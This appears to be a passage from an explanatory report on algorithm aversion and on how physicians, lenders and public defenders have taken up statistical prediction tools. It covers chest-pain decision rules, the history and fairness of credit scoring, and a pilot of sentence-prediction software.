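Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested a different explanation, that people give up on a formula once they have seen it make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played a business school admissions officer. They had to use facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how real students had ranked against their classmates. The researchers also built a statistical model that used the same facts.

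The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they turned out, another saw the model's forecasts and the outcomes, a third saw both, and the fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for 10 more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own.

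In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. In two of these experiments, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers and made nearly twice as much error as the model. People also avoided the model when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in their own judgment cannot fully explain the result. Across the five experiments, 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of practice forecasts saw the model do better overall. Even these people were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its results, although in one of the four experiments this difference could have been due to chance.

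The participants judged the model's errors more harshly than their own. In the first experiment, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, while those who had seen the model's forecasts rated it at 2.49. Seeing their own mistakes had little effect on their confidence in themselves. Participants also overestimated how accurate both the model and people would be. In the largest experiment, those with no practice expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. They expected a person to get about 17, and the true figure was two.

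Telling people in advance how accurate a model is may not be enough to persuade most of them to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told 288 participants that a model for predicting students' mathematics scores was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to take its forecasts unchanged or not at all, only 32 percent took them. The share was 76 percent among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent among those who could overrule half of the forecasts. These two groups also made smaller errors than the first group, because more of their members relied on the model.

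How far people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47 percent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. That rose to 71 percent when they could move each forecast by five or 10 percentiles, and 68 percent when they could move it by two. An adjustment of two percentiles is far too small to correct for a "broken leg", so its value lay in making people more willing to use the model. The federal parole board had similarly let examiners depart from its guidelines in writing, although they had far more room to do so.

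Other experiments seem to contradict the idea that people distrust algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight. Some read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm was an average.

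Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved toward the advice, as a share of the distance between it and their first guess. A person who guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163 and moved to 152 would score 9/20, or 0.45. People averaged 0.45 when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. Experiments on predicting hit songs and romantic attraction gave the same result, though researchers who tried to guess the outcome of one of them predicted the opposite.

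The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with other advisers, and their participants had not watched it fail. People in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues who had not seen the model perform also tended to choose it. The results suggest that people start out fairly willing to use a formula but become less willing when they see it err or when the alternative is their own opinion.

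Nearly all these participants were students or online workers with a few dollars at stake. But Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. These professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. If clinicians resemble them, it would be hard to introduce a formula in an emergency department, because the physicians there are experienced and see many of the formula's errors for themselves.

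### A cardiac formula in a Pittsburgh hospital

Chest pain can be a sign of acute cardiac ischemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, as in a heart attack or unstable angina. Most patients with chest pain do not have it, but physicians admit many of them to coronary care units to be safe. By 1984 researchers had developed a formula, the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, that estimated the probability of ischemia from four facts in the patient's history and three features of the electrocardiogram. In a trial at several hospitals, it reduced unnecessary admissions to coronary care by 30 percent. Its developers expected general use to prevent 250,000 such admissions a year.

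Corey and Merenstein tested whether the formula would work in an ordinary hospital without a research team on hand. They ran a randomized trial at a 250-bed community hospital in Pittsburgh from October 1984 to March 1985. For each patient who consented, staff opened a sealed envelope containing a worksheet. Every worksheet asked for the same seven facts, but only half had a table for converting them into a probability, which physicians were free to ignore. Because physicians in both groups had to consider the same facts, the comparison isolated the effect of the probability itself.

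The formula remained accurate. Its predictions correlated closely with the actual rates of ischemia (0.925), and it gave an average probability of 52.5 percent to patients who had ischemia and 28.1 percent to those who did not.

The evidence that the table helped was weaker. Corey and Merenstein counted a false alarm when a physician diagnosed ischemia in a patient who turned out not to have it. In the intermediate care unit, which took lower-risk patients, false alarms fell from 71 percent of diagnoses to none, but this result came from only 16 patients. In the coronary care unit, they rose from 18 to 45 percent among 22 patients, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Physicians in the trial missed no cases of ischemia, with or without the table. Corey and Merenstein did not claim an overall benefit.

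During the trial, staff enrolled only 58 of 462 eligible patients, or 12.6 percent. The researchers then removed the consent forms and the randomization and left the worksheets in a dispenser. A physician who wanted the estimate had only to take a sheet and spend 30 to 60 seconds on it. Physicians did so for two of the next 71 eligible patients, or 2.8 percent.

Corey and Merenstein interviewed the six physicians who had used the formula most. None said it had told them anything new, and none wanted to keep it. Only one thought it took too long. More than one complained about particular items. For example, the formula could give the same probability to a patient whose electrocardiogram showed an obvious heart attack and to one with an old right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. After seeing an error like that, physicians trusted the formula less in later cases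 too. Dietvorst and colleagues later produced the same pattern in the laboratory.

The complaint had some merit, because a formula that misjudges an obvious heart attack is flawed. But physicians can recognize an obvious heart attack without a formula. The formula was meant to help with borderline patients, where both its errors and its successes would have been much harder to see.

### A benefit too rare for one doctor to notice

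Corey and Merenstein attributed the physicians' indifference to how rarely the tool changed a decision. In the earlier trial, it cut unnecessary admissions by 30 percent by changing the decision for only one in 16 patients with chest pain. A physician who judges a tool by memorable cases will therefore have few to consider.

Suppose the formula has an independent one-in-16 chance of changing the decision for each patient. A physician who tries it on 10 patients then has a 52 percent chance of seeing it change no decisions. The six physicians in Pittsburgh together saw 64 percent of the 58 enrolled patients, or about six each. About half of the worksheets had no table, so the average user probably saw the estimate about three times. The chance that it changes no decisions in three patients is 82 percent. When the physicians said they had learned nothing new from the formula, they were probably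 describing their own experience correctly.

The rare successes are also hard for physicians to recognize. If the formula leads a physician not to send someone to coronary care and the patient turns out to be fine, nothing memorable happens, whereas an absurd estimate is obvious immediately. But a hospital that sees 1,600 patients with chest pain a year and counts its admissions could expect about 100 changed decisions, enough to show up in its records. The people who compile those figures are therefore best placed to see the benefit, but individual physicians, who cannot see it, decide whether to use the worksheet.

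In a commentary printed with Corey and Merenstein's article, the physician Stephen Gehlbach added that doctors consider some errors worse than others. They would much rather admit too many patients than miss a heart attack, but most decision tools recommend doing less. He also suggested that doctors welcome new scanners and laboratory tests, often on weak evidence, because these do not compete with their own reasoning.

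Gehlbach cited a similar case, in which researchers had published a list of signs that make a skull X-ray worthwhile after a head injury. At one hospital, almost 80 percent of the skull X-rays that residents ordered were for patients with none of these signs. The residents said they disagreed with the criteria, felt pressure from patients or colleagues, or ordered the X-rays routinely, but they did not cite fear of lawsuits.

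### What happened in later trials

Researchers at a university hospital attached a validated chest-pain rule to the back of the emergency department's data forms so that physicians would be unlikely to overlook it. The 68 physicians reported looking at the rule for 115 of 252 patients, or 46 percent, and said it changed only one decision. If it had changed one decision in 16, the total would have been about seven. Physicians with more training were less likely to use the rule, and those who ignored it mostly cited confidence in their own judgment or lack of time.

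At one 100-bed rural hospital, the formula seems to have worked without anyone using it. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997) describes a trial there in which researchers gave residents cards with the Pittsburgh formula's probabilities and took the cards away every other week. Having the cards made no difference to how often residents chose coronary care over an ordinary monitored bed. But the odds of choosing coronary care had already fallen to about a sixth of their earlier level after a departmental conference, held at least six months before the trial, where the residents learned about the formula. Their decisions had become as accurate as the formula could be at its best, whether or not they consulted it.

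The researchers suggest that learning about the formula had taught residents which facts to focus on. Similarly, in the federal parole experiment, writing down their own risk estimates changed board members' decisions almost as much as seeing the table did. The hospital study compared one period with another at a single site, so something else may have caused the drop. If the explanation is right, though, counting worksheets can understate a formula's contribution, and some physicians who decline to use a formula may already have gained most of its benefit.

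A larger study at Cook County Hospital in Chicago, published in 2002, achieved more by putting more effort into adoption. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Critical Review Form*, a journal-club assessment of the study, Brendan Reilly and colleagues introduced a chest-pain rule with intensive training and regular reminders. They compared 207 patients from before the change with 1,008 treated while the rule was in use and 246 from a year after the hospital stopped recommending it. They measured efficiency mainly by the share of patients without major complications whom physicians sent to an observation unit or an unmonitored ward instead of a more intensive bed. The reviewers conclude that efficiency improved, mainly because physicians stopped sending very-low-risk patients to monitored beds, and that safety did not suffer. They report efficiency rates of 21 and 36 percent but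 assign the lower rate to the period with the rule, which contradicts their conclusion and is presumably a mistake.

This was not a randomized trial, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the result. The reviewers also doubted that every hospital would have the right beds available, or that every physician would accept the remaining risk. Even in the very-low-risk group, 0.8 percent of patients had a major complication within 72 hours.

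That unease may explain the outcome of a randomized trial in the Netherlands of the HEART score, which adds up points for the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. According to Medical Xpress' *Using HEART score to risk stratify patients with chest pain is safe*, nine hospitals switched from usual care to the score one at a time, in random order, during 2013 and 2014. Among 3,648 patients, the rate of major cardiac events within six weeks was 1.3 percentage points lower with the score, and the trial met its standard for showing that the score was no less safe than usual care.

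Yet the score brought no significant change in early discharges, return visits or use of health care, probably because physicians calculated it but kept admitting and testing patients with low scores. They had some excuse, since until the trial ended nobody had established that it was safe to rely on the score in daily practice. The researchers estimated that using it could save the Netherlands €40 million a year.

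### Many rules do not beat physicians

Some physicians think their colleagues use too many decision rules. In *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, Morgenstern (2023), an emergency physician, argues that most rules have never been shown to merit use in his specialty. One of his main pieces of evidence is a review of 131 studies of decision aids published in the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* from 1998 to 2015. Only 15 of the studies compared the aid with physicians' own judgment, and the aid did better in only two of those.

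The systematic review by Sanders and colleagues supports the same conclusion, and its individual studies show why. In a study of 7,940 patients who might have had a blood clot in the lungs, physicians' judgment identified 69 percent of the patients with clots and correctly cleared 70 percent of those without. The Wells score, a widely used rule, identified 68 percent and correctly cleared 72 percent. Another rule, tested on 8,138 patients, identified 96 percent of those with clots, compared with 71 percent for judgment, but correctly cleared only 25 percent of the others, compared with 69 percent for judgment. A hospital that adopted this rule would miss fewer clots but scan many more people. Sanders and colleagues also warn that in most of the studies, the people applying the rule may have known the patient's true diagnosis, which would tend to make the rule look more accurate than it is.

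Rules can also be less accurate outside the place where they were developed. The San Francisco Syncope Rule, for patients who have fainted, identified 96 to 98 percent of serious cases in its developers' studies. According to Morgenstern, three later studies elsewhere found about 90 percent, and another found 74 percent. Physicians who had told Grove and Meehl that a formula might not suit their patients would have been right about this rule.

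Even a rule that remains accurate may not help. In a randomized trial of a Canadian rule meant to reduce CT scans after head injuries, the share of patients scanned rose from 63 to 76 percent in the six emergency departments that introduced it. It also rose in the six comparison departments, from 68 to 74 percent. The difference between the groups could have been chance, but the rule clearly did not achieve its purpose. How much a rule helps depends on what physicians were doing before. A rule for children's head injuries was followed by a fall in scanning from 21 to 15 percent in a place that scanned heavily, but it made no significant difference in Italy, where the starting rate was 7.3 percent.

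Morgenstern's evidence about particular rules is stronger than his general argument. He reasons that a rule built from factors doctors already consider can hardly beat them, since it contains only part of what they know. Goldberg's equations are a counterexample, because they contained only the clinicians' own habits and still did better by applying them consistently. Morgenstern also writes that nobody had tested the HEART score in practice, which overlooks the Dutch trial. But he makes a good point about the Ottawa ankle rule, which physicians use to decide when to X-ray an injured ankle. He suspects that doctors have used it for so long that it is now part of their judgment. A new comparison might therefore find that doctors do as well as the rule even though the rule had improved medicine, much as the residents in the rural hospital matched a formula they no longer needed to look at.

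Emergency physicians therefore had better grounds for declining many of their rules than psychologists had for rejecting formulas in principle. If nobody has compared a rule with physicians' own judgment, a physician who ignores it is declining an endorsed practice at best. But some physicians set a standard that is harder to defend. *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries*, a systematic review, reports a 1998 survey in which 52 percent of emergency physicians would use only a rule that never missed a case. A lung-clot rule that met this standard would clear few patients, since even the existing rule, which caught 96 percent of clots, could clear only a quarter of the patients without them. In the same survey, 90 percent of the physicians rejected the idea that rules take too long, and 73 percent rejected the idea that they are too rigid for individual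 patients, so time and rigidity were not the main obstacles.

In another survey covered by the review, half of the physicians said they would adopt the Canadian head-injury rule if colleagues were using it and happy with it. Colleagues' satisfaction is a reasonable guide to whether a rule is easy to use, but each colleague sees too few patients to tell whether it works.

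## Lenders and credit scoring

A company that makes small loans is better placed to judge a prediction formula than an emergency physician who tries one on a few patients and may never see it help. The lender makes thousands of similar decisions, records how each turned out and loses money on the bad ones. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest American consumer lenders used statistical prediction, while parole guidelines were still new.

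### How a scorecard works

A credit scorecard lists questions about an applicant and gives points for each answer. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes how analysts build one. They collect past loans, sort them into "goods" and "bads", and look for facts known at the start that separate the two. An old rule of thumb calls for at least 1,500 bads. A typical card uses only eight to 15 facts, because many of the others overlap. The analysts then test the card on loans they did not use to build it.

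Lenders have to decide what counts as a bad loan. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) gives examples that range from one missed payment to three months without payment.

The card below belongs to an invented lender, which is considering an applicant for a small loan.

| Question | Points available | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years at current address | 5 for under two, 12 for two to five, 20 for more | Three | 12 |
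| Housing | 8 for renters, 22 for owners | Rents | 8 |
| Years in current job | 4 for under one, 12 for one to four, 20 for more | Two | 12 |
| Bank accounts | 0 for none, 10 for checking only, 18 for checking and savings | Checking only | 10 |
| Earlier loans | 0 if paid late, 10 if none, 20 if paid on time | None | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **52** |

The points on modern scorecards usually come from a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds that a borrower will repay. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds, so a lender can add up points instead of doing a more complicated calculation.

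Managers then choose a cut-off, the lowest score at which the lender will make the loan. Suppose the lender earns $200 when a borrower repays and loses $1,000 when one defaults. For every 1,000 applicants, its past loans suggest these results:

| Score | Applicants | Defaults if all get loans | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 300 | 9 | $49,200 |
| 60–79 | 300 | 24 | $31,200 |
| 40–59 | 200 | 28 | $6,400 |
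| Under 40 | 200 | 60 | −$32,000 |

With a cut-off of 60, the lender makes 600 loans, has 33 defaults and earns $80,400. With a cut-off of 40, it makes 800 loans, has 61 defaults and earns $86,800. The lower cut-off nearly doubles defaults but earns the lender $6,400 more, and the applicant with 52 points gets a loan.

A group is worth lending to if its default rate is below 200/(200 + 1,000), or 16.7 percent. If each default cost $1,500 instead, the limit would fall to 11.8 percent. With the same forecasts, the lender would then lose $7,600 on the applicants with 40 to 59 points, so 60 would be the better cut-off.

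Analysts often use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to measure how well a card separates borrowers who default from those who repay. It is the largest gap, at any score, between the percentages of the two groups that fall below that score, and it ranges from 0 for no separation to 100 for perfect separation. Here the gap is largest at a score of 60, where 72.7 percent of defaulters and 35.5 percent of those who repay score lower, so the statistic is about 37.

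### From finance companies to mortgages

Writers on credit used to group the elements of risk under "three C's", which *Findings of Risk Factor Studies* (Durand 1941) lists as character, capacity and capital. Durand's study for the National Bureau of Economic Research compared samples of good and bad instalment loans. In an appendix, he analyzed the samples with discriminant functions, formulas that weight several facts so that the totals separate two groups as sharply as possible. Most academic histories of credit scoring start with this study, but Poon finds it unclear how much it influenced lenders. Some lenders developed scoring independently. Spiegel's, a Chicago mail-order company, reportedly had a system in the 1950s that teams of women ran with punch cards and 42-pound calculators.

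In 1956, William Fair and Earl Isaac founded Fair Isaac, the California company that made credit scoring a product. Poon (2012) recounts in *What Lenders See* that the firm wrote to 50 of the country's top consumer lenders, offering to calculate the odds that an applicant would repay, and only one replied. It was reasonable for the other 49 to ignore the offer, because the firm had not yet built a scorecard and its idea was untested. The lender that replied, a subsidiary of the large finance company American Investment, had two scorecards by 1958, one for the St. Louis area and one for Louisiana. By 1969, seven regional scorecards covered American Investment's 800 offices.

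Fair Isaac designed its scorecards for clerks in small towns who had no calculators and knew no statistics. Building a card took far more work than using one. Analysts traveled to loan offices and photographed handwritten files page by page. Housewives working at home then turned the photographs into numerical codes for a few cents per application. A custom card cost about $32,000. Credit reports cost two or three dollars each, and a lender could sometimes approve an applicant on the other answers without buying a report. At those prices, a lender recovered the cost of a card after avoiding about 10,700 to 16,000 reports.

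The Federal Reserve describes the early acceptance of credit scoring as "rather slow". Large retailers and finance companies adopted it first, in the late 1950s. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest commercial banks, finance companies and credit card issuers used it. Many small or new lenders could not have done the same, because they could not afford a custom scorecard or had too few past loans to build one from, so their delay reflected a lack of knowledge more than slowness to adopt what was known.

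Generic scores, which any lender can buy, closed much of that gap. Analysts build them from the records of credit bureaus, which collect repayment histories from many lenders. Fair Isaac had long maintained that a scorecard built for one lender's customers would not work for another's, and it gave up this principle only after a struggle and at its clients' request. The first widely available generic scores date from 1987.

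Mortgage lenders adopted credit scoring later. In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, recommended generic scores for the loans they bought. Poon dates their decision to 1995, while a footnote in the full *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* reports that they used scores in their automated underwriting systems in 1994. The two dates probably refer to different steps. By 2007, Fair Isaac estimated that its FICO scores were used in more than 75 percent of new mortgages.

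### Loan officers and overrides

Scoring reduced the authority of the people who met the applicants. A loan officer who believed in the three C's could form an impression of an applicant's character in person, but the scorecard had no place for it. Officers could also point out that credit records contain mistakes, and the Federal Reserve accepts that an officer who studies an application individually might spot an error that would go uncorrected in a score. Mortgage brokers, according to Poon, blamed FICO scores when lenders turned their clients away during the housing boom of the early 2000s.

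Judgment had its own weaknesses, because loan officers with different experience looked at different facts and weighed them differently. Many lenders also set a series of requirements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and rejected any applicant who failed one. Banks chose whom to send credit card offers in much the same way. A Fair Isaac analyst wrote in 1986 that such rules were good at removing bad prospects but also removed many good ones. Under a point system, a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another.

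The officers' views mattered less than those of the physicians in Pittsburgh, because the officers did not decide whether to use the scorecard. Executives bought it, set the cut-off and told their branches to apply it. Poon describes it as a tool that helped credit managers gain control over their own operations. Its sellers could also promise managers either fewer defaults on the same number of loans or more loans at the same default rate, a choice the managers understood.

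Lenders still left room for overrides. According to the Federal Reserve, some set a minimum score for lending, but it was perhaps more common to give staff a sheet that tied ranges of scores to interest rates. Some sheets were grids that combined the score with another factor, such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Like the parole board's grid, they set out the lender's policy in advance. Staff could weigh other information alongside the score.

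A lender can check overrides that approve applicants more easily than overrides that refuse them. Suppose the invented lender loses $1,500 per default and sets its cut-off at 60. Of all applicants with 40 to 59 points, 14 percent default. An officer who approves some of them adds to profit if fewer than 11.8 percent of those approved default, and the lender will soon know whether the officer can pick that well. But if the officer refuses people who scored 85, nobody will find out whether they would have repaid. Scorecards have the same gap, because analysts know the outcomes only of loans that were made.

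A cut-off also lets outsiders see that a lender uses credit scores. If applicants just above a certain score get noticeably better terms than those just below it, the lender must be using the score. Argyle, Nadauld and Palmer found such FICO thresholds at 173 of the 326 car lenders they studied in *Credit Constraints and Search Frictions*. The other 153 don't necessarily ignore scores, since they may adjust terms more gradually.

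### A score as a legal defense

Between 1972 and 1976, Congress debated which facts lenders should be forbidden to consider. Some of the largest retailers and finance companies testified against the bans and gave similar explanations of how scoring worked. Poon found that they were all describing the system of one consultant, Fair Isaac, without naming it. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and widened it in 1976. The act bars lenders from discriminating by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or marital status, and limits how they may consider age.

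The Federal Reserve wrote Regulation B to implement the act, and few other laws define a validated practice so precisely. In the text that Lexaris reproduces, the regulation defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically", and gives special status to systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". To qualify, a system must use data comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, and must serve the lender's legitimate business interests. Its developers must validate it by accepted statistical methods, and its users must revalidate it periodically and adjust it if it loses accuracy. The Illinois parole table of 1938 would have failed this last requirement within a few years.

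This status has very little formal effect. The trade site BankersOnline explains that the definition exists to govern how lenders may use an applicant's age. The Federal Reserve (2010) told Congress that lenders may treat age as a predictive factor only in a validated system, and even then may not count it against anyone aged 62 or older. BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores* adds that credit bureau scores leave out age, so they do not have to meet the definition.

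The status has helped lenders more in arguments about discrimination. The Federal Reserve explained in 2007 that a practice a lender applied to everyone could still be illegal, on grounds of disparate impact, if it fell harder on a protected group and had no sufficient business justification. It thought the factors in a statistically sound model were likely to have such a justification. A lender that relied on its officers' impressions would have found this much harder to show. FICO, as Fair Isaac now calls itself, uses the point in its marketing. In MBA NewsLink's *MBA Premier Member Profile*, it describes its score in the regulation's words and says it warrants that the score complies with the act.

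A sound model could still be unlawful if another model would have served the lender as well with less effect on a protected group, or if a factor predicted repayment mainly because it was a proxy for membership in that group. A lender that overrode its model for some groups and not others also took a legal risk, because it could be treating similar applicants differently. Lenders therefore had both legal and financial reasons to keep overrides few and consistent.

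The law cannot have started the spread of scoring, because the first commercial scorecards came 16 years before it. But most large lenders had adopted scoring within a few years of its passage, so the law may well have persuaded some that were hesitating.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over the regulation in July 2011. Under its official interpretation (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2014), the rules cover decisions made by judgment as well as by score. The regulation also entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons, and a low score is not a sufficient reason.

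### What lenders gained

*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) studies a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. Applicants' household income averaged about $28,000, and borrowers paid close to 30 percent interest. Until mid-2001, the company did not look at credit bureau records. Staff at each dealership asked applicants about their income, family and work, and every buyer had to pay at least $600 up front. The company then introduced its own credit score, raised the minimum down payment to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest applicants, and let safer ones borrow enough for better cars.

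Einav and colleagues compared sales in 2000 with those in the first year of scoring. Profit rose by about $1,000 per loan, on loans that averaged about $9,000. Among high-risk applicants, nearly one in four bought a car before scoring, and less than half as many did afterward. The default rate among these buyers fell from 70 to 62 percent, and profit per loan rose by $1,205. Low-risk applicants bought cars about as often as before, but they paid an average of $1,125 more for cars that cost the company only $431 more, and profit per loan rose by $1,059.

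These figures measure what scoring was worth to the lender. Much of the gain from low-risk buyers came from higher markups, and many high-risk applicants went without a car, although most of those who had bought one before had defaulted. Profit per high-risk applicant fell slightly because fewer of them bought cars, but it did not fall if the roughly $1,000 the company spent handling each loan is included.

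This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes between the two periods could have affected the results. But the applicants were similar, the company had not changed its advertising or sales incentives, and profit rose at every dealership. Unemployment was somewhat higher in the second period, and adjusting for the local economy made the estimated gains larger.

The dealerships also provided a test of the old worry that scoring discards useful impressions gathered by local staff. The 2009 paper found little sign that differences in profit between dealerships had narrowed, but the published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2013), reports that they did narrow. The later finding suggests that some managers had been better than others at judging borrowers, and that the score made up for part of the difference.

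A randomized experiment gives stronger evidence on accuracy. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams studied 140,000 car loan applications randomly assigned to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit, and 6.8 percent fewer of them defaulted. In the published version, people did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex, risky ones. This contradicts the usual defense of human judgment, that rules can handle routine cases but experts should take the difficult ones. The gap was also wider where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, so incentives may explain some of their poor results.

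The effect on the public is harder to measure. The Federal Reserve concluded that scoring had probably made credit cheaper and easier to get, but it could not separate this effect from those of cheaper computing, looser limits on interest rates and banks' freedom to expand across state lines. Scoring had been common for decades by the time Congress asked about its effects, so a proper before-and-after study was no longer possible.

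### Fairness and secrecy

Critics of scoring argue that it penalizes minorities even though it leaves out race. To investigate, the Federal Reserve matched the credit records of 301,536 people with Social Security Administration data on race, sex and age, and followed their accounts for 18 months from June 2003. It ranked their scores from 1 to 100. The average rank was 54.8 for Asian Americans, 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. Differences in age, sex, marital status and neighborhood, including an estimate of income, accounted for more than half of the gap between Black and white people and about three quarters of the gap between Hispanic and white people.

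The study found that in every group, people with higher scores had fewer serious delinquencies. The researchers also built their own model and re-estimated it in ways that removed any influence of race. The scores barely changed, which suggests that the items in the model were not proxies for race. Scores also did not overstate the risk of lending to Black borrowers as a group, who fell behind more often than other people with the same scores. Wealth or employment history might explain the difference, but the researchers had no data on either.

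These results rebut the claim that scores are a disguised measure of race, but they don't settle whether the outcome is fair. If Black families have less wealth to fall back on when someone loses a job, an accurate score will turn that disadvantage into refusals and higher interest rates. Black borrowers also paid higher rates than white borrowers with similar scores, and adjusting for loan type, lender and location reduced this difference without removing it. The study could not establish whether the remaining difference came from staff discretion or from legitimate factors missing from the data.

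The study found a clearer flaw in how scores treated recent immigrants. Their short American credit histories made them look like young people, so their scores underestimated how reliably they repaid. The Federal Reserve suggested adding rent payments and credit records from their home countries. The length of a person's credit history also partly stood in for age, but it predicted repayment in its own right, so leaving it out would have made scores less accurate. The study found that keeping it and changing its weight could remove the age effect with less loss of accuracy.

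Another common complaint is that scoring formulas are secret. Companies that sell scores publish only general information about how they are calculated, so a rejected applicant cannot check the arithmetic as a federal prisoner could with the Salient Factor Score. The Federal Reserve replied that judgment is opaque too, because officers in the same firm may follow different, unwritten methods. In the Federal Reserve's own study, however, researchers were able to test two commercial scores on hundreds of thousands of people without knowing the formulas, which they could not have done with loan officers' opinions.

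That does little for an individual who wants to know what went wrong. Pressure from the public and legislators brought some openness. California passed a law on the subject in 2000, and the threat of a federal rule led Fair Isaac to set up a website where people could pay to see their scores. A 2003 law entitled Americans to a free copy of their credit reports every year, so they could at least look for mistakes in the data.

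### Why lenders moved before parole boards

Lenders adopted scoring only a little faster than parole boards did. Most large lenders used it by the end of the 1970s, nearly 40 years after Durand's study. The federal parole board put its guidelines into use 45 years after Burgess published his table. The two fields differed more in how many organizations had adopted the method by then.

One explanation is that lenders see their losses quickly, bear those losses themselves and face pressure from the investors who buy their loans. Quick feedback cannot account for much of the difference, because analysts who build generic scores usually follow borrowers for 18 to 24 months, and the researchers who tested the Salient Factor Score followed released prisoners for two years. Parole boards could have learned from their results about as fast as lenders did, but most did not collect the figures.

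More importantly, a lender that keeps its loans profits from the good ones and loses money on the bad ones, so a better forecast increases its earnings. A parole board did not suffer when it kept someone in prison needlessly, but could expect public blame when someone it released committed a serious crime. Scoring also saved staff time and the cost of credit reports, which gave executives a reason to buy it even if they doubted that it was more accurate. Fair Isaac made its money by persuading them to buy it. Poon argues that credit scoring took a common form across the United States largely because of the firm's persistence. The sociologists who built parole tables had no comparable business behind them.

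But a strong financial motive did not always lead to quick adoption. The used-car company bore its own losses, and about 35 percent of its loans defaulted within a year. It still did not adopt scoring until 2001, 43 years after the first commercial scorecards and 14 years after generic scores became widely available. Einav and colleagues report that its old approach was typical of high-risk car lending at the time. Many of its executives attributed the change to a senior colleague with a quantitative background who was hired in the late 1990s. Some of the delay was reasonable, because standard scores were not designed to distinguish among people who nearly all had poor credit, and the company needed several years to develop and test its own. But it could have started much earlier, and waiting cost it $1,000 a loan.

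Loan buyers help to explain why mortgage lenders adopted credit scoring, but not why card issuers and finance companies did so earlier, since Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not back scores until the mid-1990s. A lender that sells a mortgage passes much of the risk to the buyer, so it has less reason to improve its own forecasts. The buyer has more reason to want good forecasts, and it can compare scores, but it cannot interview thousands of borrowers or check the impressions of the officers who did. Once Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest buyers, recommended scores, a lender that wanted to sell its loans had good reason to use them whatever its officers thought.

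Buyers want information that is easy to compare, but a good decision may need more than that. Bhidé (2017) argues that limiting what lenders consider about a borrower makes it easier to package loans into securities on a large scale, and describes this as a trade-off. Poon links the arrival of FICO scores in mortgage lending to the financial arrangements that later collapsed in the global crisis. Generic scores leave out the borrower's income and the value of the house, so a lender could use a validated score for every applicant and still make loans that many of them could not afford.

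## Judges and public defenders given prediction tools

Executives at a lending company could order their branches to use a scorecard, but nobody in a court has that kind of authority over how a judge or a defense lawyer weighs a case. A legislature can require judges to consider a risk score, but the judges still decide. Public defenders, whom the government pays to represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, must serve their clients' interests. Researchers have studied what both groups do with prediction tools, and in several studies they could separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes.

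### Sentence forecasts for public defenders

Public defenders advise clients on plea bargains, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter charge or sentence. Good advice depends partly on predicting the sentence the judge would give. Suppose a prosecutor offers two years, and the judge usually gives 18 months in similar cases. The client should probably hold out for less, but a lawyer who wrongly believes that three years is normal will recommend taking the offer.

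In January 2016 David Abrams, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, emailed the head of a public defender's office to propose testing a tool he had built with Megan Stevenson. It estimated the range of likely outcomes from facts such as the offense and the client's criminal history. The email appears in *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016), a post on the criminal defense blog Simple Justice. Abrams wrote that his earlier work had found large disparities in public defenders' results, mainly because of differences in plea bargaining. He expected the tool to help inexperienced lawyers most, and thought it could also help a lawyer convince a skeptical client that a plea offer was good.

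*Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that gave public defenders sentence-prediction software. Zhao, a student who worked for Abrams, describes what appears to be the same project, a year-long pilot at the Las Vegas public defender's office. A machine-learning model used similar past felony cases to predict how likely a client was to be incarcerated and for how long, based on the offense, criminal history, age and judge. The researchers randomly chose which attorneys and cases would get predictions, and attorneys read them on a password-protected website.

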